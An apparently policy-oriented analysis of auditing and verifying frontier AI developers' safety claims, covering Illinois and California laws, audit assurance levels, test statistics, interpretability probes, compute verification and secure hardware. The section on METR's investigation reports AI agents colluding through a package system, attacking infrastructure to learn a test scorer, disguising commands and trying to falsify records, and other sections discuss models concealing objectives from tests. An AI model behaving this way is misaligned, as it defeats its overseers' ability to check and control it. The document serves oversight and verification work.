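Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York doesn't require them. The Illinois act uses California's thresholds. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

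The developer picks the auditor and pays the bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. No state body licenses auditors or approves the choice. The act sets no limit on how many years one firm may serve or how much of its income may come from a single client.

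Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. If a company's framework promised an isolated test environment, this should cover the network settings and connection records, because the auditor has to check compliance with the framework. But the act refers only to materials, not to the model itself or interviews with staff. An auditor could reasonably argue that she can't assess a company's internal controls, as the act requires, without interviewing the people who operate them. She would have a weaker argument for being allowed to run the model.

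The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who finds that a company exaggerated a safeguard should report it. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, and the text doesn't extend the audit to it, although Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the whole act. An auditor could examine incidents only through the framework, which has to explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

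In a signed report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and lists the auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, so they may learn no more than the public. To see the redacted parts, the Attorney General would probably need an investigative subpoena under some other law. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and five years after that, so it should still exist.

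Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An unfavourable report is not itself a violation, but failing to follow the framework is, and the report would help him find such failures. Neither he nor the agency can order an extra audit after an incident or have the auditor look into a further question. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, since the 30 days start only when the developer receives the report. It also sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

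### California's voluntary scheme

Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, taking effect on 1 January 2027. According to CIO Dive, these bodies will assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 provides for a register along with standards for auditors' independence and integrity.

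An earlier version of SB 813 was more ambitious. It would have created a state commission to write minimum standards based on legal requirements and advanced safety standards that went well beyond them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted text is only 1,669 words long, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

AB 1405 may not do much for frontier AI either. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described its standards as applying to audits under any state statute. If the final law kept that limit, the standards would not apply to audits that frontier developers commission voluntarily, because SB 53 doesn't require audits. The state couldn't make a developer hire a good auditor, though it might be able to remove a bad one from the register.

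### Pledges and bills in Washington

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The White House called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The FTC might still be able to act against a company that publicly promised an audit and never commissioned one, because the promise would be a false statement. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

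Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator present during testing could ask about a monitoring alert on the day it appears, whereas an auditor who arrives a year later has only the log. But because these promises are voluntary, a company can restrict what the evaluator sees or end the arrangement.

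The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would rely more on government testing than on private auditors. It would create a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced models and help arrange independent assessments. The bill has not passed and will lapse with the current Congress. The terms of the FRONTIER Act are still unsettled. A federal audit law could displace Illinois's audit law, which lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard if that standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

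| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the auditor? | Guaranteed access | Who sees the result? | Can an agency act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer in full; officials and the public with redactions | Yes, the Attorney General can sue over a breach |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No guaranteed access to a frontier developer | Depends on the contract | Only under other laws, such as SB 53 |
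| White House accord | The developer | None in law | The developer decides | Only under other laws |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer invites them | None in law | The developer decides, unless the contract says otherwise | Only under other laws |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The Energy Department would run the programme | Code, training data and model weights on request | The Energy Department | Yes, with fines of at least $1 million a day |

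The European Commission, by contrast, can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, so the provider does not choose them.

### How deep an audit can go

An Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that they had found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing such systems, and offered a proposal to help fill the gap.

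Under one definition, frontier AI auditing means that outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to information the company doesn't publish, so running a benchmark on a public chatbot doesn't count as an audit.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor who looks only at the main product might accurately report that it is well controlled but miss a more dangerous model that the company uses internally. Such an audit would miss cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which an internal model did most of the damage. A finding can also go out of date within days if the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Audit conclusions should state the conditions on which they depend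 and lapse when those conditions change.

The four "AI Assurance Levels" in the proposal differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
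| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems outside the samples |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
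| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams, inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

To check a claim that a test environment is isolated, a level 1 auditor would read the company's description and probably accept it. A level 2 auditor would compare the description with a sample of the network logs and ask the staff how they handle alerts, but might still miss an opening that appeared only on days outside the sample. The Illinois act gives auditors enough access to documents for much of the work at level 2, but a developer could commission an audit closer to level 1 and argue that it had complied.

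The estimates also show a weakness in the Illinois penalty. A level 2 audit may cost more than $1 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation, so a company might save money by skipping its first audit. However, everyone would notice the missing report, and the penalty for the next violation could be three times as large.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was much shorter than any of these audits, and OpenAI set most of its terms. METR's two researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research made three visits, totalling six days, between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about the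 test.

The agreement excluded several questions that an official would ask first: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how well OpenAI investigated it and whether the planned fixes were adequate. METR's work also stopped at 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents went on compromising the company's infrastructure after that date. On 26 August, the day METR's report came out, OpenAI published its own report, which METR had not seen or checked. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters.

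OpenAI gave the investigators no direct access to its infrastructure, so they had to ask for data. They received transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. From this, they established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate through the system that supplied their software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

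METR also checked whether the records OpenAI gave it were complete. The company first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which it had already supplied. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that their data covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An official could check subpoenaed documents the same way if she had two sets of records to compare.

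Other points rested on OpenAI's word:

- OpenAI said that it had chosen 26 June as the start of the period because a model first gained administrator access to the package system then. The agreement did not let METR confirm this.
- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR saw no sign of redaction.
- OpenAI said that it had locked the internal model, which the investigators couldn't query, away from its own researchers too.
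- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

METR's findings could matter to the deception clause in California's definition of a critical safety incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that the agents tried to falsify their records but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their target was the automated scorer. OpenAI could therefore argue that the clause doesn't apply, while the Attorney General could respond that the agents were tampering with records that OpenAI's staff would read. An auditor can supply the facts for this dispute, but a court would have to decide what the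 clause means.

### Objections to outside audits

Enron's collapse in 2001 is a good example for critics of auditing. Its auditor, which depended on large clients for its income, had approved misleading accounts. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues don't think that is enough, because an auditor may still hope to be rehired. They want limits on how much an auditor earns from one client, waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and a public body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron.

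The income limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI. In other fields, a client usually counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm that earned all its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each. The firm would need other customers, or somebody else would have to pay. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act. If legislators let the state choose the auditors and recover their fees in the same way, the developer would still pay but would no longer choose its auditor.

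Refusing payment doesn't fully remove the problem. METR took no money from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. It still needed the company's permission to enter, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes every important redaction. It also acknowledges that its researchers' worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

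The shortage of auditors is probably a harder problem than the cost. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost a company that only just qualified as a large developer 0.2% of its revenue. But many of the people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that build them, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding such shares and let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. The Illinois ban seems to cover only the audit firm, whose report must list any conflicts among its staff. Large accounting or consulting firms could also bring in specialists as subcontractors. Several contributors to Brundage and colleagues' proposal work for organisations that might be paid to carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market growing.

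AI could do some of the reading, but METR's experience is a reason for caution. Its researchers used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of output. The researchers found errors they had missed for some time and expect others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol is also an OpenAI model and had carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation.

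Developers also object that every auditor is another way for model weights or trade secrets to leak, especially if the same firm audits their competitors. Other industries deal with this through non-disclosure agreements, separate teams and rooms from which nobody may remove documents. Software can also let an outsider run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

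The Illinois act lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on site. These are reasonable precautions for model weights, but a company could apply them to every document. An auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend her findings a year later, and officials who doubt her report would have no working papers to examine.

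## Testing whether a technical claim is accurate

Even with a company's records or a working copy of its model, officials need a test whose result would be different if the company's claim were false. The best test depends on whether the claim is about a safeguard, a training run or an incident. This section covers cases where officials have both this access and people able to use it.

### Re-running a safeguard test

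Suppose a developer claims that its filter fails to block 0.1% of dangerous requests. An official sends 300 dangerous requests and the filter blocks them all. This result is consistent with the claim, but also with a failure rate almost ten times higher. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 4.9% for a rate of 1% and 300 requests. At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the official needs about 2,995 requests with no failures.

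An official could also mistake a single failure for proof that the developer lied. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 300 runs will show at least one failure 95% of the time. But if a developer truthfully reports that its filter fails once in 1,000 requests, the same test will still show at least one failure 26% of the time.

| Failures in 300 runs | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
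|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| Exactly one | 22% | 15% |
| Exactly two | 3% | 22% |
| Three or more | 0.4% | 58% |

Exactly one failure is more likely if the developer's claimed rate is correct than if the rate is 1%, so an official choosing between those two rates should be slightly more inclined to believe the company after seeing that result.

Two failures are better grounds for doubt, since a truthful developer shows two or more only 3.7% of the time. But an agency that tested 30 truthful claims and made an accusation whenever it saw two or more failures would wrongly accuse about one company on average. If it waited for three failures, it would rarely accuse an honest company, but it would miss a filter with a 1% failure rate 42% of the time. Running more tests reduces both kinds of error. In 3,000 runs, a truthful developer should have about three failures, and a developer whose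 filter is ten times worse should have about 30. An agency that made accusations only at ten or more failures would wrongly accuse the truthful developer about 0.1% of the time and almost never miss the one with the worse filter.

An agency also can't demand 2,995 clean runs and treat any failure as contradicting the company's claim. A filter with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. The clean-run standard suits a company that wants to prove its claim, though the company would need a filter much better than advertised to have a good chance of passing.

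An official may be able to check the claim without running the model, by reading the developer's own test log. If the company published "0.1%" and the log shows only 300 clean runs, the figure might be true, but the company had no good evidence for it.

A new test can contradict the old one only if it measures the same thing. The failure rate depends on the requests, so an official who writes harder ones will find more failures without showing that the company's figure was false. To repeat the test, she needs the original requests, the same versions of the model and the filter, and the company's definition of a failure (whether a partial answer counts, for instance). The runs must also be independent, because sending one request 300 times mostly measures how the filter handles that request.

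Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria rather than only validate the ones the company chose. That is the right way to judge whether a filter is good enough. But an official who wants to show that a published figure is false has to start from the company's method, however weak it is. Even repeating the company's test exactly can give a misleading result, because models may behave differently when someone is testing them.

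### What behavioural tests can't establish

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argue that tests that look only at what a model does cannot verify some safety claims, however many times the tests are run. Such tests include standard evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The claims they discuss are that a model has no hidden objectives, that it will not take steps towards escaping control, and that its dangerous capabilities stay below some limit.

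They argue that a model that conceals an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective. The filter calculation doesn't help, because it assumes that the test conditions resemble the ones that matter. A model that would pursue its hidden objective only in a situation no tester has tried will show zero failures in 300 runs or in 3 million.

The paper accepts behavioural tests for many other purposes, such as measuring bias, measuring how well a model handles specified kinds of input, and showing that a model has a capability. They become a problem when a law or a company treats them as proof that something is absent. The paper calls this "fragile assurance", meaning that outsiders can't reproduce the check or that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, though the claim may still be true.

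The logic is sound, and it applies to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Tests could have proved OpenAI wrong by eliciting that ability, but if they failed to elicit it, a better test might still have succeeded.

The paper is weaker on what "governance now demands". It compares 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks with the access that outside evaluators normally get, and concludes that evaluators could not fully verify the claims under any of them. It reaches this conclusion for California by inferring what a developer would have to know for its transparency report to be meaningful, but a company can comply with SB 53 without claiming that its model has no hidden objectives.

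The paper also wrongly says that California dropped civil penalties when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. SB 53 was one of only four entries checked against the original legal text. The other 17 came from secondary sources, so the paper's ratings are best treated as rough.

An official who suspects a false statement has an easier problem than the paper's title suggests, because she is usually trying to disprove a claim. One well-documented case of deception is enough to disprove a developer's claim that its model never deceives its staff. Companies tend to make more cautious claims, such as "we found no evidence of deception". That is a claim about their own testing, so their test records can contradict it. But even if she finds no contradiction, she can't certify that the model is honest.

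Seth and Sankarapu would supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. They propose three kinds:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as a pattern associated with deception.
- Activation patching replaces part of that activity with activity from a different input, to find out which parts cause a behaviour.
- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant pattern appeared during safety training.

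In a blind contest run by Marks and colleagues, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, did much better than a team without access to the training data. This result is encouraging, but that team's lack of data could explain much of the difference.

They also cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If deception is rare, even that 1% can make most flags false. For example, if one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and an official runs the probe on 100,000 answers, it will flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive answers and about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly nine flags in ten will be false. The probe would be useful for choosing which answers to read, but a flag alone would be poor evidence for an accusation.

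In the paper's pilot scheme, a verifier would set the pass marks in advance, then try to reproduce the company's evidence within a fixed computing budget, for example one day on a single advanced chip. It would publish the result even if the attempt failed. According to the paper, this is feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but still aspirational for models above about 405 billion.

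The paper concedes that a probe might give reproducible results without measuring what matters. Officials would then have replaced one weak proof with another that looks more scientific. It therefore proposes requiring the three kinds of evidence to agree. That should help, although the paper acknowledges that a developer could also train a model to do well on the probes.

### Checking training claims

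Officials can check most claims about training against several records, each of which leaves room for a false account.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | How a false account might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs, which record the programs that ran on each chip | Computing time and dates | The company labels part of the run as an experiment, or edits the logs |
| Cloud bills | Computing time and dates, from another company's records | Bills may not show what ran on the chips, and part of the run may have used chips that the developer owns |
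| Chip inventory and electricity records | The most computing the company could have done | The company attributes the extra capacity to other work |
| The model's size and the amount of training data | Total operations, by calculation | The company understates either figure |
| Saved copies of the model from during training | Which data the company used, and in what order | The company trains the model further after the last saved copy |
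| Signed records of the run | That nobody has changed the record since | The record was false when the company signed it |

Errors in computing totals matter most near a legal threshold. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips running at half their top speed reach SB 53's threshold in 58 days. If the company reports an average of 35% instead, the total is only 7 × 10^25 operations and the run appears to fall outside the law, even if the number of chips, the dates and the bills are all accurate.

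Companies commonly reach about half of the theoretical maximum in training, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so a utilisation of 35% should prompt questions. But an honest company could have a utilisation that low if its software is inefficient.

The official can also estimate the total from the size of the model and its training data. For the usual kind of language model, a standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 10^26 operations. If this estimate and the job logs differ widely, at least one of the company's figures is probably wrong. The official can then re-run a short piece of the training program and count the operations directly.

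Baker and colleagues wrote their working paper with agreements between countries in mind, so they consider more determined cheating than a regulator would normally expect. They suggest electricity meters on servers to count chip-hours, along with cameras and packaging that shows tampering. A company could still hide work even if its chip-hours were accurate. For example, one server might be able to do 100 units of task A or 200 of task B in a day, and a second 200 of A or 100 of B. The company could report that the first did A and the second did B, for a total of 200 units, when it had really assigned the tasks the other way round and done 400. Officials could counter this by rejecting accounts that use the servers so inefficiently.

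Assuming perfect efficiency would be the opposite mistake, because an honest company could not account for all its computing capacity and would seem to be hiding a training run. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming an efficiency that companies can achieve in practice. If results are ambiguous, they suggest first asking for clarification and running a focused investigation, and considering temporary pauses or partial penalties only if those don't settle the matter.

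It is harder to show that a company did not carry out a large training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the company account for everything it ran in its data centres and show that the total matches their full capacity. This works only if officials know about all the data centres, including any that the company rents.

The main proposal for checking claims about training data is to repeat part of the training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights and a record of which data it used. A checker starts from one saved copy, repeats the training with the recorded data, and sees whether the result matches the next copy. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 chips about 12 days, if each sustained 10^15 operations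 a second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a test of the model's memory. Models tend to remember data they have just seen, so a saved copy should do unusually well on the data that the company says came immediately before it. A determined company could still defeat either method. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial repeat is an unsolved problem. A company could also keep an honest record of the main run and then train the model further on undeclared data. To rule that out, officials need to compare the last saved copy with the model the company uses.

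They can do this with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes digitally signed records that link the hash of the finished model to the start and end times of training, the versions of the data and code, and a checksum (a similar code) of the training logs. This would make it hard to change the dates later. But the signature can't show that the record was true when it was signed, and a company could write the whole record afterwards unless it had given the hash to an outsider at the time.

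A company that gives a false account of a training run may also need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees what the company has declared about their own work and asking whether it is right. An engineer who doesn't know of any violation might still notice that the declared dates are wrong. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a company could defeat this check if it divided the work carefully and its staff were loyal.

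### Attestation and secure hardware

To repeat a test or a training run, officials usually have to either obtain the company's model or trust the company's computers. Attestation is meant to avoid both by providing hardware-backed proof that a particular program, such as a safety test, ran on a particular model.

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor with encrypted memory, designed so that the computer's owner can't read or alter what is inside. When the sealed area starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software in it and signs the hash with a secret key designed never to leave the chip. Outsiders can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

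Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that works this way for safety tests:

1. The developer and the auditor check the signature, so that each knows what software is running in the sealed area.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The sealed area runs the test and releases only the overall score. The signed result includes hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions, and goes into a public log.
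4. The company can later run the model for customers in a similar sealed area, which attaches proof to each answer that it came from the tested model.

If officials knew the hash of the model they tested, the company could not claim afterwards that they had tested the wrong version. If they also knew the hash of the model in use, the company could not secretly give them a better-behaved one for the test.

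Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using sealed areas on Amazon's cloud service. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed copy run on a GPU, the type of chip normally used for AI.

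The sealed system's main drawback was speed. It ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. The paper puts its cost at 21.7 times the GPU's, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without the sealed area.

Either way, a small test is affordable. If each of the 2,995 runs in the filter example used 1,000 tokens, the test would cost about $174 in the sealed system but take nearly 19 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with built-in protection could cut the overhead to about fivefold.

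Model size is the more serious obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protected GPUs could not split one model between them, while the largest models need many GPUs. Seth and Sankarapu wrote in 2026 that sealed systems still can't run models above about 405 billion parameters without prohibitive costs. The method also requires everyone to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several of these systems. Attestation shows which test ran on which model, but it can't make a bad test informative. It also wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI's test environment was isolated, because that depended on the network around the model.

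*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies secure hardware to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Its system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model that they aren't allowed to see. AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The cloud company saves the data at the edges of each block and gives the customer hashes of that data. After training, the customer picks random blocks, and a sealed area of the hardware repeats their calculations and compares the results.

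This made training take 11–36% longer on language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, depending on the model and the size of the blocks. On the larger model, the saved data took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 87,000 gigabytes.

A false account is easier to catch when the cheating affects more of the training run. If a company tampered with 100 blocks out of 1,000, a customer who checked only ten would catch it 65% of the time. If it skipped a quarter of the training steps, a customer who checked 5% of the blocks would catch it 87% of the time. But if it altered a tenth of the model's parameters in a single step, the customer would have only a 50–75% chance of catching it even after checking half of the blocks. An official could check more blocks, or concentrate on the ones that matter most for the suspected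 cheating. Jin and colleagues found that checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model would give at least a 98% chance of catching a company that had corrupted a tenth of the data.

AFTUNE would need changes before regulators could use it. It assumes that the customer supplied the training data and settings and so knows what should have happened. A developer that trains its own model chooses the data and settings, so a successful check would show only that it trained the model as it declared. AFTUNE also starts from an existing model whose hash everyone accepts, and doesn't show how the company made that model.

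Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove mathematically, without revealing the details, that it did a calculation. They would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far too slow at present. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra computation for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Checking incident reports

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. The same distinction applies to a company's list of incidents.

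Checking one entry is fairly straightforward. Suppose a company reports that its model read files on another firm's server for two hours on 3 June. The model's transcript should contain the commands it gave, and the network log should show when the connection opened and how much data passed through it. The company's ticketing system, where staff record problems and their responses, should show when someone noticed the access. The other firm's server may have its own record of the files being read. To escape detection, a false entry would have to match all of these records, and the company doesn't control the last one. If the times differ, the official should first rule out ordinary explanations such as different time zones.

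The logs may also be wrong. OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands during the July attack, so the most reliable records are those kept on systems the models could not alter.

To check whether a list of incidents is complete, the official has to look for events that the company left out, without knowing when or where they happened. She can start with the alerts that staff closed without reporting anything, pick some at random and have someone else review them. As with the filter, a clean sample doesn't rule out mistakes. If the company closed 20,000 alerts and she finds no mistakes in a sample of 300, up to about 1% of the 20,000, or 200 alerts, could still be incidents that it should have reported. The sample also doesn't cover incidents that never set off an alert, or that staff discussed only in a meeting.

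Ticket numbers can reveal deletions. If the system numbers tickets in order and some are missing, the company should be able to explain why.

Outside records allow a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from a company's list. If victims have recorded 20 intrusions by the company's models and 15 of them are on the list, that suggests the list covers about three-quarters of such incidents. The true share is probably lower, because the company is more likely to have noticed the intrusions that victims noticed.

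The official also needs to decide what belongs on the list. Many intrusions fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the company may have acted lawfully in not reporting an event that appears in the logs. It would be more useful to ask the company for every case in which a model got around a control, whatever the outcome, and then work out which ones it had a duty to report. Finding one omitted case would show that the company's answer was incomplete, but even a long search that found none would not prove it complete.

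## The staff and test facilities agencies have

Running such tests takes engineers, computing power and a secure place to keep a company's model. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, but it can't make a company cooperate, and neither can CAISI, its American counterpart. The European AI Office can make companies cooperate, but it has far fewer evaluators. American officials with subpoena powers mostly work in offices staffed by lawyers.

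### The European AI Office

Published figures for the AI Office's staff vary, partly because some cover the whole office and others a single unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, mostly people with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times count of about 40 in late September. The safety unit seems to have grown little, if at all, as enforcement began.

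In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* gave a lower figure of about 125 staff for the whole office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported the same figure in September 2025, so it may be out of date.

A second unit, for regulation and compliance, also works on enforcement. Together the two units employed 71 people when the powers took effect, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Not all of them check models, because the office also supervises chatbots and other AI systems.

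On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil (2026), *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, Fortune). These are probably the same jobs as the 40 or so enforcement posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), though neither source confirms it. The Commission invited applications for those posts until 8 September and expects to fill them during 2027 if the EU budget allows, so it had probably not hired the 38 people at the time of the report. Some posts will go to lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and the Commission doesn't say how many will go to technical specialists. The contracts initially last one year and can run to six.

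The office may struggle to fill the technical posts. Applicants must be EU citizens and speak two EU languages. Transformer found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

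Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said they need at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough.

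The office relies on outsiders for some of its expertise. The 60 members of its scientific panel aren't permanent laboratory staff. They took up two-year terms in June, and their fields include frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission announced in August that the office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser on matters that include model testing.

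Private contractors are building many of the tests. In 2025 the office put out a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six contracts. Five cover particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The contractors for these five will describe how the harm could happen, build new tests and run more complex evaluations on request. The new tests will be private to the Commission, which is useful because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them well. The sixth contract covers software and cloud computing for testing AI agents.

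A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). If the tender were divided equally among its contracts, each would receive about €1.5 million. METR received about $400,000 worth of free model use for its Hugging Face study. Paying for that much use would take more than a fifth of an average contract.

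If the Commission demanded a model's weights, it would need somewhere to run them. The EU co-owns supercomputers that may be powerful enough, but researchers share them, and a company could reasonably object to putting its most valuable file on a shared machine. The Commission is building secure test environments that could address this objection. Otherwise, officials may have to test the model on the developer's own computers, where the developer could more easily substitute a different version.

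### The UK AI Security Institute

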